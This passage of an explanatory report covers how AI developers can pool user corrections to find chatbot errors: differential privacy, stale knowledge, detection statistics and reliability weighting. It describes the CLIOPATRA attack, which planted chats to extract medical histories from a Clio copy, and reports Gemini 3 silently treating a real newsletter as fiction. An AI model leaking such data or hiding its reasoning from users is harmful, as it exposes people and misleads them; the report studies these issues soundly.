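| +2 or −2 | 6% each |
| +3 or −3 | 2% each |
| anything further from 0 | 3% in total |

The true count is 240, and one of those corrections came from Ines, a civil servant whose employer wants to know whether she sent it. The developer adds a random number to the count and publishes 241. If Ines's correction is in the data, the random number was +1, which had a probability of 17%. If it isn't, the true count is 239 and the random number was +2, which had a probability of 6%. The published figure is therefore 2.7 times as probable with her correction as without it, and no other figure would be stronger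 evidence that she sent it. If her employer initially thought there was a 50% chance that she did, the figure can raise that to at most 73%, even if the employer knows who sent all the other corrections.

This protection barely affects accuracy, because the published count is within 3 of the true one 97% of the time. Stronger protection makes the count less accurate. With ε at 0.1, Ines's employer can't become more than 52.5% sure, but the published count will be off by more than 30 about one time in twenty. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 240 corrections, but it would make the count of 18 objections to the drug advice useless, because that case depended on the difference between 18 objections and the 10 that a right answer would have drawn.

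The developer also has to protect the list of names. If users can type anything, a name's presence on the list shows that somebody typed it. The developer can solve this with *private partition selection*, which means publishing only names that enough people have typed, with some randomness in the cutoff. Rask would almost certainly make the list, but a name that only two users typed almost certainly wouldn't.

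Each published count should also keep the question and the alternative together. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, notes that most earlier work publishes separate counts for each attribute. From separate counts, a developer might learn that 300 people disputed an answer about Kestria and that 240 people named Rask, but not whether the 240 were among the 300.

### Urania and provably private insights

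Urania, developed at Google Research, applies differential privacy to a process like Clio's. It finds cluster centers with a private version of k-means, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the summary, so that model never receives a conversation and can't repeat a secret from one.

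The keyword list is a serious limitation for corrections. Urania's lists had about 200 words, which might include "politics" but probably not "Teo Rask". The developer could make a list of politicians, but one made before Kestria's election might leave out the winner.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the copy's topics and produced about 3,700 clusters. At the strictest, it covered 8% and produced about 300. Even the strictest setting gave a fairly weak guarantee. The values of ε for its three main steps add up to 4, so one conversation could make a result up to about 55 times as probable. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones 62–70% of the time, but both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them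 separately.

Larger datasets help because the noise needed for a count doesn't grow with the number of conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, 2026). They had about 800 clusters left after dropping those with fewer than 50 conversations. They also had Gemini answer multiple-choice questions about each conversation, including whether the user wanted to correct a factual error in an image. The answers could show how common such requests were, but not which facts were wrong.

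Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so the total ε could be ten times as large for someone who complains about Kestria in ten conversations. If ε is 1 for each conversation, the limit rises from 2.7 to 22,000, which is nearly meaningless. The guarantee also covers only the published results, so it doesn't stop an employee from reading the original conversations.

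Google addressed both problems in a system for its Recorder app, which transcribes audio on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that the phone encrypts a transcript before uploading it, and only approved programs running in secure hardware can decrypt it. There, a small language model sorts the transcripts into categories. Google receives only the noisy totals, with ε set to 1 per user, however many transcripts they contribute. The code is public, so outsiders can check what the approved programs do.

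Lagzdin and Ramage suggest asking of each conversation, among other things, whether the user is frustrated, and a developer could ask about disputed claims in the same way. But the system they describe counts categories and doesn't yet discover clusters, so the developer would have to know in advance what to ask about. It also ran a model with only 4 billion parameters, which might miss more pushback than a larger one. Its privacy protection depends on hardware that Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge has known weaknesses.

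### The dispute over Clio's privacy

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could defeat Clio's protections by adding specially written chats to the data it analyses. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system, and their targets were artificial medical chats mixed with real WildChat conversations. When their copy used Qwen models, they extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false results, knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models the figure was about 17%. The attack succeeded less often as the number of chats grew. Automatic auditing failed to detect major leaks.

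The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter limits on access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures can be enough without a formal guarantee. One of the researchers, Kairouz, also worked on Urania, which offers such a guarantee, but the group's argument doesn't depend on Urania being a good alternative.

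In August 2026, Anthropic published cluster summaries from its studies with outside researchers. It had first given the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. A higher minimum would also hide more of the rare errors that a developer might want to find.

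Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, because it announces the sampling period only after a study and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They add that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough chats. That might take millions, which malicious actors have reportedly managed.

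The audit is good evidence that the published summaries didn't expose anyone, but it didn't test what would have happened if someone had planted chats beforehand. Differential privacy would limit any leak in that case too, because its guarantee holds whatever other conversations are in the data.

### Faults that users found before the tests did

Users complained about Claude for weeks in 2025, and again in 2026, before Anthropic found the causes. Both times, Anthropic needed to find a pattern in the complaints, but grouping them by topic might not have revealed it.

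Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives this timeline for the first case:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A routing error starts sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. |
| August 25–26 | Two more bugs appear. One sometimes puts Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discards the most probable next word. |
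| August 29 | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests among servers makes the routing error much more common, and complaints jump. |
| August 31 | The routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. |
| September 2–4 | Anthropic makes the first repairs. |
| September 18 | Anthropic finishes the last ones. |

The early complaints could look like ordinary variation because the routing error affected so few requests. Suppose that Sonnet 4 handled a million requests a day, that 1% of them normally drew a complaint, and that the error doubled this rate for the 0.8% of requests it affected. Total complaints would rise from 10,000 to 10,080. Chance typically moves such a total by about 100, and real feedback varies more. But the 8,000 misrouted requests would draw 160 complaints instead of 80, which is almost impossible by chance. A developer that counted complaints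 for each group of servers could notice this increase without reading any conversations.

The complaints also seemed to contradict one another. After one request went to the wrong server, a user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but on Amazon's Bedrock service misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems, so it didn't immediately link the jump in complaints on August 29 to that day's change. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

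The privacy controls described earlier slowed the diagnosis further because engineers couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Anthropic thanked users on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. It later promised tools for investigating such reports while preserving users' privacy.

In the 2026 case, the obstacle was different. On April 10, Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, about two weeks after introducing it. Anthropic says the bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and that it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's own engineers, who took more than a week to confirm the cause. The instruction to write shorter replies had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic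 removed it on April 20, four days after releasing it.

Some users complained that Claude Code was forgetful, and others that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused both problems, because discarding the old reasoning also made the system reprocess more text. Clio would probably have put these complaints in different clusters. Grouping them by software version, or by whether the session had been idle, would have been more likely to reveal the common cause.

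These are the company's own explanations, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save money, not to reduce delays. The bug would explain the complaints whichever motive the company had.

### Consent and retention

According to Anthropic's privacy pages, employees can't see raw conversations through Clio. The company's studies with outside researchers excluded business and API customers, and the one about Claude Code included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Google's Recorder system takes transcripts only from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. These rules add another selection effect, because people who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't. Leaving out business customers could also remove many of the specialists who would notice an error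 in their own field.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic's usual retention policies apply to the data Clio analyses. A developer can keep a differentially private count indefinitely without weakening its privacy guarantee, so it doesn't need to keep the conversations to have a record that about 240 people named Rask as prime minister. But once it deletes them, nobody can check whether the software misclassified "Rask runs the country" as a claim about the prime minister. Conversations that users chose to submit as feedback are the easiest to justify keeping for such checks.

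## Detecting facts that changed after training

A count of corrections is more useful when the developer also knows their dates. If Teo Rask replaced Marta Oblin on 8 May, objections to her name should be rare before that day and common after it.

Pooled corrections work best for facts that changed after training, because users have information that the model lacks. By contrast, most of vos Savant's readers had all the information they needed to solve the Monty Hall puzzle, but reasoned badly and got it wrong. After an election, the model cannot work out who won from older data, while users tend to agree on one name, which the developer can look up. Most of them learned it from the same few news reports, but this does little harm if the reports are accurate.

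Some changes go unnoticed by the public. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, give the example of beta-blockers, which doctors once prescribed routinely after certain heart attacks. Later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Few patients would know, so user objections wouldn't suddenly increase when the guidance changed, and the developer would have to monitor the guidelines directly.

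### Chatbots that denied the news

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users then described similar arguments with chatbots, including some about who held political office. According to Karpathy, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he sent the model articles, images and Wikipedia entries, but it dismissed them as AI-generated and listed the supposed giveaways. He also thought he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, and he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

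Karpathy's setup was unusual, but other users had similar trouble. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the writer Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future, and it returned its edits without mentioning this. Blair found out only because Google displays a summary of the model's reasoning. A user who read only the edits would have had nothing to object to. In April 2025, a user on Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, in which the model attributed dates in 2025 to "a system clock issue". When challenged, it apologised and then said that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

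On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Associated Press had published a report by 8:35 that morning (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). Hours after the raid, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

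Wired blamed the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagreed. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so more likely ChatGPT hadn't searched the first time. Perplexity's spokesman said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud".

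A model that answers correctly about one event can still have the same problem with another. When Full Fact retested Grok on a false story about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok corrected its earlier mistake but this time denied that he was mayor. Full Fact used Grok's developer interface, which may behave differently from the consumer app.

These cases show that a model can reject a true correction even when the user supplies good evidence, but not how many users objected or whether a developer counting objections would have noticed the error sooner.

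### Outdated knowledge inside the model

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty reveals which facts have changed, such as who coaches a team or leads a government. The six open models tested were often just as confident about outdated answers, so methods based on uncertainty, consistency or apparent truthfulness did little better than guessing. The paper measured how often each method ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one. The methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where guessing scores 0.5.

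The researchers did better with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which scored between 0.80 and 0.93. In a simulation where a developer could check only a fifth of the answers, the probe found 63% of the stale ones, while a measure of the model's uncertainty found 45%. The probe can flag the name of Kestria's prime minister as probably out of date, but the developer still needs users or a reference source to supply the new name.

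Models can also give outdated answers about changes that happened before their cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha et al., 2026) tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. The models defaulted to the older name for 4–10% of the facts for which they could produce the newer one. Starting the question with a date, as in "As of 2024", recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these errors. *LLMLagBench* (2025) also found that some models have several partial cutoffs. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a correction just because the change happened before the official cutoff.

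### What web search solves and what it leaves

Chatbots answer questions about recent events much more accurately when they can search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reports. Four of the six scored above 90%. Turning off search lowered scores on the US and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. Scores were about 16 points lower in a smaller test without answer options. Most errors in the main test came from failing to find the right source.

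The assistant may not search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. But on the prompts where Claude had searched, its answers scored slightly higher for factual accuracy with search disabled.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran a search for more than 90% of questions about recent news. Both did worse when the question had no time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". "Who is the prime minister of Kestria?" has no such cue.

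Even when a model searches, it may not find the current answer. In *Look It Up*, a paper since updated with tests from August 2026, Kale (2025) asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. The models searched for 87.5–93.9% of the questions, but the best got only 71.4% right. When Kale gave them a summary of the top two Google results, they got 85–91% right. Most failures came from badly worded searches or from outdated and unreliable sources.

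A model can also find the right page without reading it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered that Chriss was still chief executive, citing an old article on PayPal's site. Across seven model configurations, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had read only the search snippets, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

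Models sometimes give the answer they learned in training even after reading the new one. Walters and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a prompt containing a footballer's current Wikipedia page and a false statement that he still played for his old club. When the model answered with the old club, its activations had favoured the new club at first, then switched back to the old one in the final layers. Earlier studies report different rates of this error. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one study in which models kept to their memory 47% of the time with another in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the text, which was fluent and detailed in the second study but had only a name swapped in the first.

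Trusting a retrieved page can make a model abandon a correct answer if the page is old. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. In a separate test with open models, giving dates helped only a little. But when the researchers stated when the old evidence had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. An old article calling Oblin prime minister is therefore less likely to mislead a model that also has a page saying when her term ended.

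### Twelve objections in one day

Search leaves some stale answers in place, so the developer still needs a way to notice them. Suppose that on a normal day about 200 users receive the answer "Marta Oblin" and two object. On 8 May, 200 users receive the same answer, but twelve object.

If users object independently and nothing has changed, the daily count roughly follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of rare, unconnected events. With an average of two, the probability of twelve or more objections is:

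P(12 or more) = Σ e^(−2) × 2^k / k!, for k = 12, 13, 14 and so on

This comes to about 1.4 in a million. Reading that as the probability that nothing has changed would be the base-rate fallacy.

If Kestria were hosting a summit and 1,200 people received the answer that day, twelve objections would be the usual 1%.

A daily test can also miss a slow rise, such as one caused by a little-reported change that users learn about gradually. If the developer expects two objections a day, five or more will occur by chance on about 5% of days. But five a day for a week makes 35 objections instead of the expected 14, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is only about 1.7 in a million.

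A *cumulative-sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up such small excesses without needing a fixed period:

new total = old total + today's objections − 3, or 0 if that is negative

The developer can keep a running total of user objections, adding each day's count, subtracting 3, and resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. Because 3 is a little above the normal count of two a day, the total keeps falling back to zero on ordinary days. At five objections a day, it climbs by about two a day and reaches an alarm level of 20 in ten days. At twelve a day, it reaches that level in three. A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but slower detection, and the developer can choose a level by replaying old data from periods when nothing changed. The last day the total was zero gives a rough date for the start of the change, which the developer can compare with the news.

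### Testing thousands of claims at once

A result with a probability of 1.4 in a million is less conclusive than it seems, because the developer is testing many other claims too. Suppose it tests 100,000 claims a day, each with an average of two objections.

| Objections that trigger an alarm | Probability for one claim on one day | False alarms across all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | about 1,700 a day |
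| 12 | 1.4 in a million | about one a week |
| 14 | 3 in 100 million | about one a year |

The simplest adjustment, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk at 1% a day across 100,000 claims, the developer should ignore any result with a probability above one in ten million. A claim would then need 14 objections in a day to trigger an alarm, so Kestria's twelve on 8 May wouldn't be enough. If twelve more arrived the next day, the two-day total would be 24, compared with an expected four, which has a probability of about one in 100 billion. The correction would therefore delay the alarm for a real change like this by only a day.

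In practice, daily objection counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, because users read the same news and copy one another. If the average is still two but the variance is twice as large, then under a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for such data, a count of twelve or more would happen about once in 600 days. Across 100,000 claims, that would mean about 170 false alarms a day. The developer should estimate the normal variation from past counts instead of assuming it.

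Counting each alternative separately also helps. In the earlier example, mistaken objectors picked at random from twenty politicians, so at two objections a day, one would name Rask about every ten days. If ten of the twelve users on 8 May name him, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

### A real change or a hoax

A false report that Oblin has resigned could produce the same sudden jump in objections and the same agreement on Rask. So could an organised campaign, which a later section covers. Suppose that in an ordinary week the chance that Kestria changes its prime minister is 1 in 200, and the chance that a false report of a change spreads widely is 1 in 100. If both lead to the same number of objections, the probability that the change is real is only one third after a jump of any size. In the week of a scheduled handover, the chance of a real change might be 1 in 2, and the same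 jump would make it about 98% likely.

To tell a real change from a hoax, the developer needs evidence that differs between the two:

- **An official record.** A real handover leaves a dated entry on a government or parliamentary website. A hoax often leads back to a single post.
- **Related changes.** A new prime minister usually appoints new ministers, so users should start disputing those answers as well.
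- **Objections to the new answer.** If the assistant names Rask when it searches and Oblin when it doesn't, the developer can compare the two pushback rates. After a real change, few users should object to Rask. During a hoax, some of those who know better will.
- **Persistence.** Interest in a hoax often fades once people learn that it is false. After a real change, the number of objections may fall as fewer people ask, but the pushback rate should stay high for as long as the assistant keeps naming Oblin.

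Persistent pushback is informative, but it takes time to observe. If the pushback rate stayed high two weeks after 90% of real changes but only 15% of hoaxes, seeing a high rate at that point would raise the probability of a real change from one-third to 75%.

Fake evidence can also circulate about a real change. Maduro's capture was real, but EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral pictures of it were fake. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, was still debunking such images eleven days later. If a user had attached one of them to a correction saying that Maduro had been captured, the correction would still have been true. A developer should therefore check the disputed claim itself, since rejecting every correction that came with a fake picture would have discarded true ones.

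Making models more willing to believe users would replace some denials with false agreement. Suzgun and colleagues gave four chatbots questions about real news with details altered to be false. The chatbots had scored 88–96% on accurate questions but scored 19–70% on these, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. When objections surge, having the assistant search is safer than having it adopt the users' answer. However, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching for everything makes models worse at declining questions that have no answer.

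Users sometimes report a change before it takes effect. If Rask won the election on 8 May but takes office on 1 June, users who call him prime minister in between are right that a change is coming, but they are early. Until 1 June, the assistant should answer that Oblin is still prime minister and that Rask will replace her on that date.

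## Weighting corrections by the reliability of the people who make them

Suppose one of the users who names Teo Rask edits a Kestrian newspaper, and her past corrections of the assistant have nearly always been right. Another has spent months telling the assistant that nobody ever landed on the moon. The calculations so far weight their objections equally. A developer could instead give each user's corrections a *reliability weight*, based on its estimate of how often that user is right.

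### If the developer knows who is reliable

The simplest case has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and independent users whose reliability the developer already knows. The best rule is to give each user this weight and choose the answer with the larger total:

weight = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the user is right

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. It is equivalent to Bayes' theorem, because adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios. A user who is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a weight of 2.20, while one who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41. The first user's weight is about 5.4 times the second's, so she would outvote five users like the second but lose to six.

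Less reliable voters can still improve a group's accuracy if the group weights votes by reliability. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. An unweighted majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the better voters alone. Weighting the votes raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%, because the three weaker voters break the tie when the two better ones disagree.

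Corrections need an adjustment to this formula. A developer would normally know what share of a user's past corrections turned out to be right, and that share is low partly because the assistant is seldom wrong. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers were wrong, only 17% of objections were right, yet each had a likelihood ratio of 4. Putting 17% into the formula would produce a negative weight, as if an objection were evidence that the answer was correct. The developer has to subtract the prior:

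weight = log(share right / share wrong) − log(prior odds of an error)

Corrections from a user who is right half the time then have a likelihood ratio of 19, which makes them far more informative than the average user's.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Usually the developer doesn't know which users are reliable, and it can't check their verdicts against the truth because it needs the verdicts to learn the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Its method estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together.

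It describes each person with a *confusion matrix*, which has a row for each possible truth and a column for each possible verdict. This one might describe a user who disputes nearly everything:

| | User says "wrong" | User says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 95% | 5% |
| The answer is right | 60% | 40% |

A single accuracy figure would not show the difference between this user's two verdicts. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6 in favour of an error when they say "wrong", but 8 in favour of the answer when they say "right".

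The method, called *expectation-maximisation*, alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible truth. The maximisation step uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again. Suppose four users check the same five answers:

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
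| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | right | tied |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses one accuracy figure per user instead of a full matrix, and treats "right" and "wrong" as equally likely beforehand. The calculation starts with the majority's verdict on the first four answers and a 50% chance that the fifth is wrong.

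1. **First estimate of the users.** Ana and Ben match the first four verdicts and get half a point for the fifth, so their accuracy is 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Cleo's is 70% and Dev's is 50%.
2. **First estimate of answer 5.** Ana and Ben each multiply the odds of an error by 9. Cleo divides them by 2.3, and Dev, who is no better than a coin toss, leaves them unchanged. The answer is 97% likely to be wrong.
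3. **Second estimate of the users.** With all five answers nearly settled, Ana and Ben rise to 99%, while Cleo falls to 61% and Dev to 40%.
4. **Second estimate of answer 5.** The probability of an error is now above 99.9%.

That is far too much confidence to draw from four people and five answers. Ana and Ben gave identical verdicts throughout, which raises their estimated skill, but they may have used the same website. The table is also equally consistent with Ana and Ben being nearly always wrong and the truth being the reverse of every estimate. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) describe this symmetry in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. They start from the majority vote to avoid the reversed solution, but warn that it could still arise if more than half of the labels were wrong.

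### GLAD and MACE

Dawid and Skene's model gives a person the same error rates on every question. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds the difficulty of the question:

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

In GLAD, a user with an ability of 1 is right 90% of the time when a question's easiness is 2.2 and 60% of the time when it is 0.4. Getting a hard question wrong therefore lowers a user's estimated ability less than getting an easy one wrong. But easiness is always positive, so a competent user always has a better than 50% chance of being right, however hard the question. This means GLAD can't represent a puzzle like vos Savant's, which most people get wrong. The educational testing models that Wullschleger and colleagues study can, because they subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying ability by easiness.

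MACE, published by Hovy and colleagues in 2013, is designed to detect carelessness. It assumes that on each question a person either gives the true answer or responds without regard to it, and it estimates how often each person does each. It would therefore give little weight to most objections from users who type "that's wrong" after every answer to see whether the assistant will give way.

### How well the models work

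Tests of these models show modest gains that depend on how much data each person supplies. Wullschleger and colleagues compared several models on six sets of crowdsourced labels for images, music and text, and their own models came first on four, by small margins. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which used simulated votes, Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. A simpler rule, which weighted people by how often they agreed with the consensus, failed when each product had only three votes. Even hostile voters kept almost the maximum weight, probably because each vote made up a third of the consensus used to score it.

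Simple majority voting sometimes works better than weighting people by reliability. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that image-recognition models for Indian traffic learned better from majority-vote labels than from those produced by STAPLE, another method that estimates each person's reliability.

Researchers have also used these models to combine the verdicts of AI judges. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested panels of five judges on three benchmarks. With 50 items to learn from, Dawid–Skene agreed with human ratings less well than a plain average on all three benchmarks. With the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items, it did slightly better than the average.

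Dependence between judges seems to matter more than differences in their reliability. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) had six AI models judge the relevance of passages, the toxicity of comments and the accuracy of summaries. Weighting the judges by reliability, as if they voted independently, beat equal votes by one to three percentage points. Also accounting for which judges tended to vote together added another seven or eight. In a constructed example with three judges, a calculation that used each judge's true error rates but assumed independence gave one answer a probability of 97%, when the correct figure was 4%.

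### Why chatbot users are a harder case

People in Wullschleger and colleagues' datasets labelled an average of 34 to 2,600 items each. A chatbot user may correct the assistant only once, and nobody can estimate reliability from one correction. If the question has twenty possible answers, a full confusion matrix requires estimating 380 separate numbers for each user. People can also use the assistant without an account, or open a new account and lose their record.

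A user's good record on one subject may be weak evidence of their reliability on another. The newspaper editor knows who governs Kestria but perhaps not which medicines are safe to take together. Keeping a separate score for each subject would solve this, but each score would be based on even fewer corrections.

The most serious problem is that a consistent but mistaken majority can look reliable. Suppose ten users check ten answers about Kestria. Seven rely on a partisan website that is wrong about four of them, and three look up official records and get all ten right. The majority matches the website every time, so a model that starts from the majority vote estimates that the website's readers are 100% accurate and the other three users are 60% accurate. In fact, the website's readers are 60% accurate and the other three are 100% accurate, and further rounds of estimation don't correct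 the error. AI judges can fail in the same way. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) warns that a panel may agree because its members share a bias, and reports that majority verdicts were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks.

### Shrinkage and questions with known answers

If a user's only correction was right, their record is 100%, and the log-odds formula gives them unlimited influence. *Shrinkage* prevents this by pulling each person's estimate towards the average for a group, and pulling hardest on people with short records. Berend and Kontorovich do it by adding imaginary results to the real ones:

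weight = log((a + number right) / (b + number wrong))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong results. If people's reliability follows the distribution that *a* and *b* describe, no other rule makes fewer mistakes. In simulations with five experts, the unadjusted formula needed about 60 known results per expert to outperform a crude rule that weighted experts by how far their accuracy exceeded 50%.

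For corrections, the developer could start everyone with the average user's record of 4 right and 19 wrong, then subtract the prior as before:

| Corrections checked | Number right | Estimated share right | Likelihood ratio of the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 21% | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 12% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 39% | 12 |
| 100 | 90 | 76% | 62 |

One success barely changes a user's influence, and even the user with 90 successes has only about three times the influence of an average user. The choice of 23 imaginary corrections is arbitrary. The developer should add fewer of them the more users differ in true reliability.

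The table also requires somebody to have checked the corrections. Anchoring the estimates with known answers is called *seeding*. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labelled sounds and images in videos, fixed the answers to a trusted set of items and used them to set each person's initial error rates. In-house experts had no record on the crowdsourcing platform, so they started with credit equivalent to 50 correct results. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human labels to start a Dawid–Skene model of two AI classifiers.

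Labelling companies often hide test questions among real ones, but an AI developer shouldn't give users false answers to see whether they object. It can instead use corrections it has already investigated. In the website example, though, the developer would have to look up three of the four answers that the website got wrong before the model got the fourth right. After the developer looks up two, both groups appear to be 80% accurate, and the model still counts the readers as seven independent people against three.

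### Discounting sources that copy one another

If the developer knew that the seven readers had relied on a single source, it could count them as one. Research on *truth discovery*, which reconciles conflicting claims from websites and databases, offers a way to find such groups. Independent sources often agree on a true answer but seldom make the same mistake, so *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) treats shared mistakes as much stronger evidence of copying than shared true answers.

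Suppose two users are both wrong about who holds each of three Kestrian offices, and each office has nineteen wrong candidates. If they guess independently, they will name the same three wrong people about once in 6,900 times. Two users who are each right 80% of the time will both be right about all three offices roughly a quarter of the time without copying.

*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes DEPEN, a 2009 model by Dong and colleagues, as the first Bayesian truth discovery method to account for copying between sources. DEPEN starts with a majority vote and estimates which sources depend on one another. Later versions also estimate how accurate each source is. These methods repeat the estimates because a better estimate of the truth makes copying easier to detect, and detecting copying in turn improves the estimate of the truth.

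A poor starting point can make these methods go wrong. In the website example, a majority vote would make the three careful users' true answers look like shared mistakes, so the method might flag those users as copiers. To avoid this, the developer would first need some answers of its own. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the test can't detect sources that copy from a good one, since they share few mistakes. That failure is less harmful because the copied claims are mostly true.

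Individual users will rarely have corrected enough of the same answers for this test to work. It is better suited to the websites they link to, because a popular site may appear in thousands of corrections even if each user cites it only once.

### Trusted flaggers

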